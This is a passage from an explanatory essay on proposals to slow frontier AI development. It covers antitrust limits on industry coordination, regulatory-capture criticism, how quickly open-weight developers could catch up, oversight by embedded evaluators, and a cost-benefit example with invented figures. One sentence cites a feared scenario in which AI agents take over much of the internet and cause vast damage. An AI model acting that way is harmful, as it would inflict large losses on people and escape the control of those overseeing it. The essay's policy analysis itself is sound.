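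The court may not have to decide which of them is right about safety. In 1978, an engineers' association told the Supreme Court that it had stopped its members from competing on price because low bids would lead to dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court rejected this defence because the law rests on the assumption that competition is good, and only Congress can make an exception. Here, the plaintiffs would first have to prove that statements of support on social media amounted to an agreement between the companies. If they did, judges applying the same reasoning could forbid the agreement even if it would make everyone safer.

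Critics of the companies focus on how power affects competition. They speak of regulatory capture, in which an industry influences its regulation enough to make the rules serve its own interests. VandeHei and Allen (2026) report in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* that Trump adviser David Sacks applied the term to Amodei's November plan. Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield* reports that the head of the Federal Trade Commission also questioned the sincerity of companies that ask for both safety rules and exemptions from competition law. Hanley and Rao (2026) call the request for an exemption a ruse in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*.

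Amodei's September essay gives these critics some support. He writes that coordination would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". This may be the only kind of slowdown that rival companies would accept, but it would also keep the current leaders in front. But Anthropic has since delayed training its next model by at least six weeks without waiting for its rivals. It risked losing ground to them, which is some evidence that its concern is sincere. Motives don't settle the matter, because a rule can both protect the public and benefit the company that proposed it.

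A slowdown could weaken the leading companies' power or protect it, depending heavily on who has to slow down. Suppose the leading companies halve their pace while the developers of open-weight models, who are about four months behind, continue as before. The followers would gain half a month every month and catch up after eight months, provided they don't depend on copying the leaders. Power over AI would then spread, and some of the most capable models would belong to developers who had never agreed to be careful. If everyone halves their pace, the followers would need eight months instead of four to reach the leaders' current level.

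Who enforces the limits also matters. Amodei compares embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks. Karpf (2026), in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, replies that bank supervisors are effective because the government can impose serious penalties. A law could give AI evaluators similar backing, but it would also give the government more power over the companies. People who fear an alliance between a president and a leading developer might worry more about that power than about the companies' market share.

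Some forms of cooperation raise fewer conflicts. Companies could share test methods and incident reports without discussing prices or release dates. Miller argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that existing law leaves more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests. Most of the experts who answered a question in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. Sharing test results would help with safety and leave competition mostly intact, but it would not slow AI development.

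### What the matrix leaves to judgement

Even a complete matrix would not show whether a slowdown is worth its cost. Suppose, using invented figures, that a slowdown makes 100 million subscriptions, at $240 a year each, worth 10% less, so subscribers lose $2.4 billion. Amodei fears that AI agents could soon take over much of the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. If the damage were $200 billion, the slowdown would be worthwhile if it lowered the chance of such a takeover that year by more than 1.2 percentage points.

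That calculation compares safety with subscribers' losses because both have a price. It leaves out concentrated power because nobody has a defensible dollar value for a society's ability to overrule its largest companies. People who agreed on every cell could still disagree about how much concentrated power to accept in exchange for a smaller chance of catastrophe.

They would also disagree about which harms to include. Amodei expects AI to cure most major diseases within five to ten years. If he is right, delay could mean many preventable deaths, and an analyst who cares about this would add a row for lost benefits. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, would give far more weight to China. Lifland thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, which is longer than the American lead and so would probably require an international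 agreement. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project, where Lifland works, estimated that Anthropic's delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days.

Separate categories did not hide the connection between safety and commercial power in this prominent case, since commentators had made it within a week of Amodei's first essay. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, pointed out that Amodei's own company was leading the race he wanted to slow down. Noah (2026), in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI*, supported regulation but warned against leaving it to Anthropic and OpenAI. However, the court hearing the lawsuit may have authority to rule only on competition, whatever the judge thinks about the other two harms.
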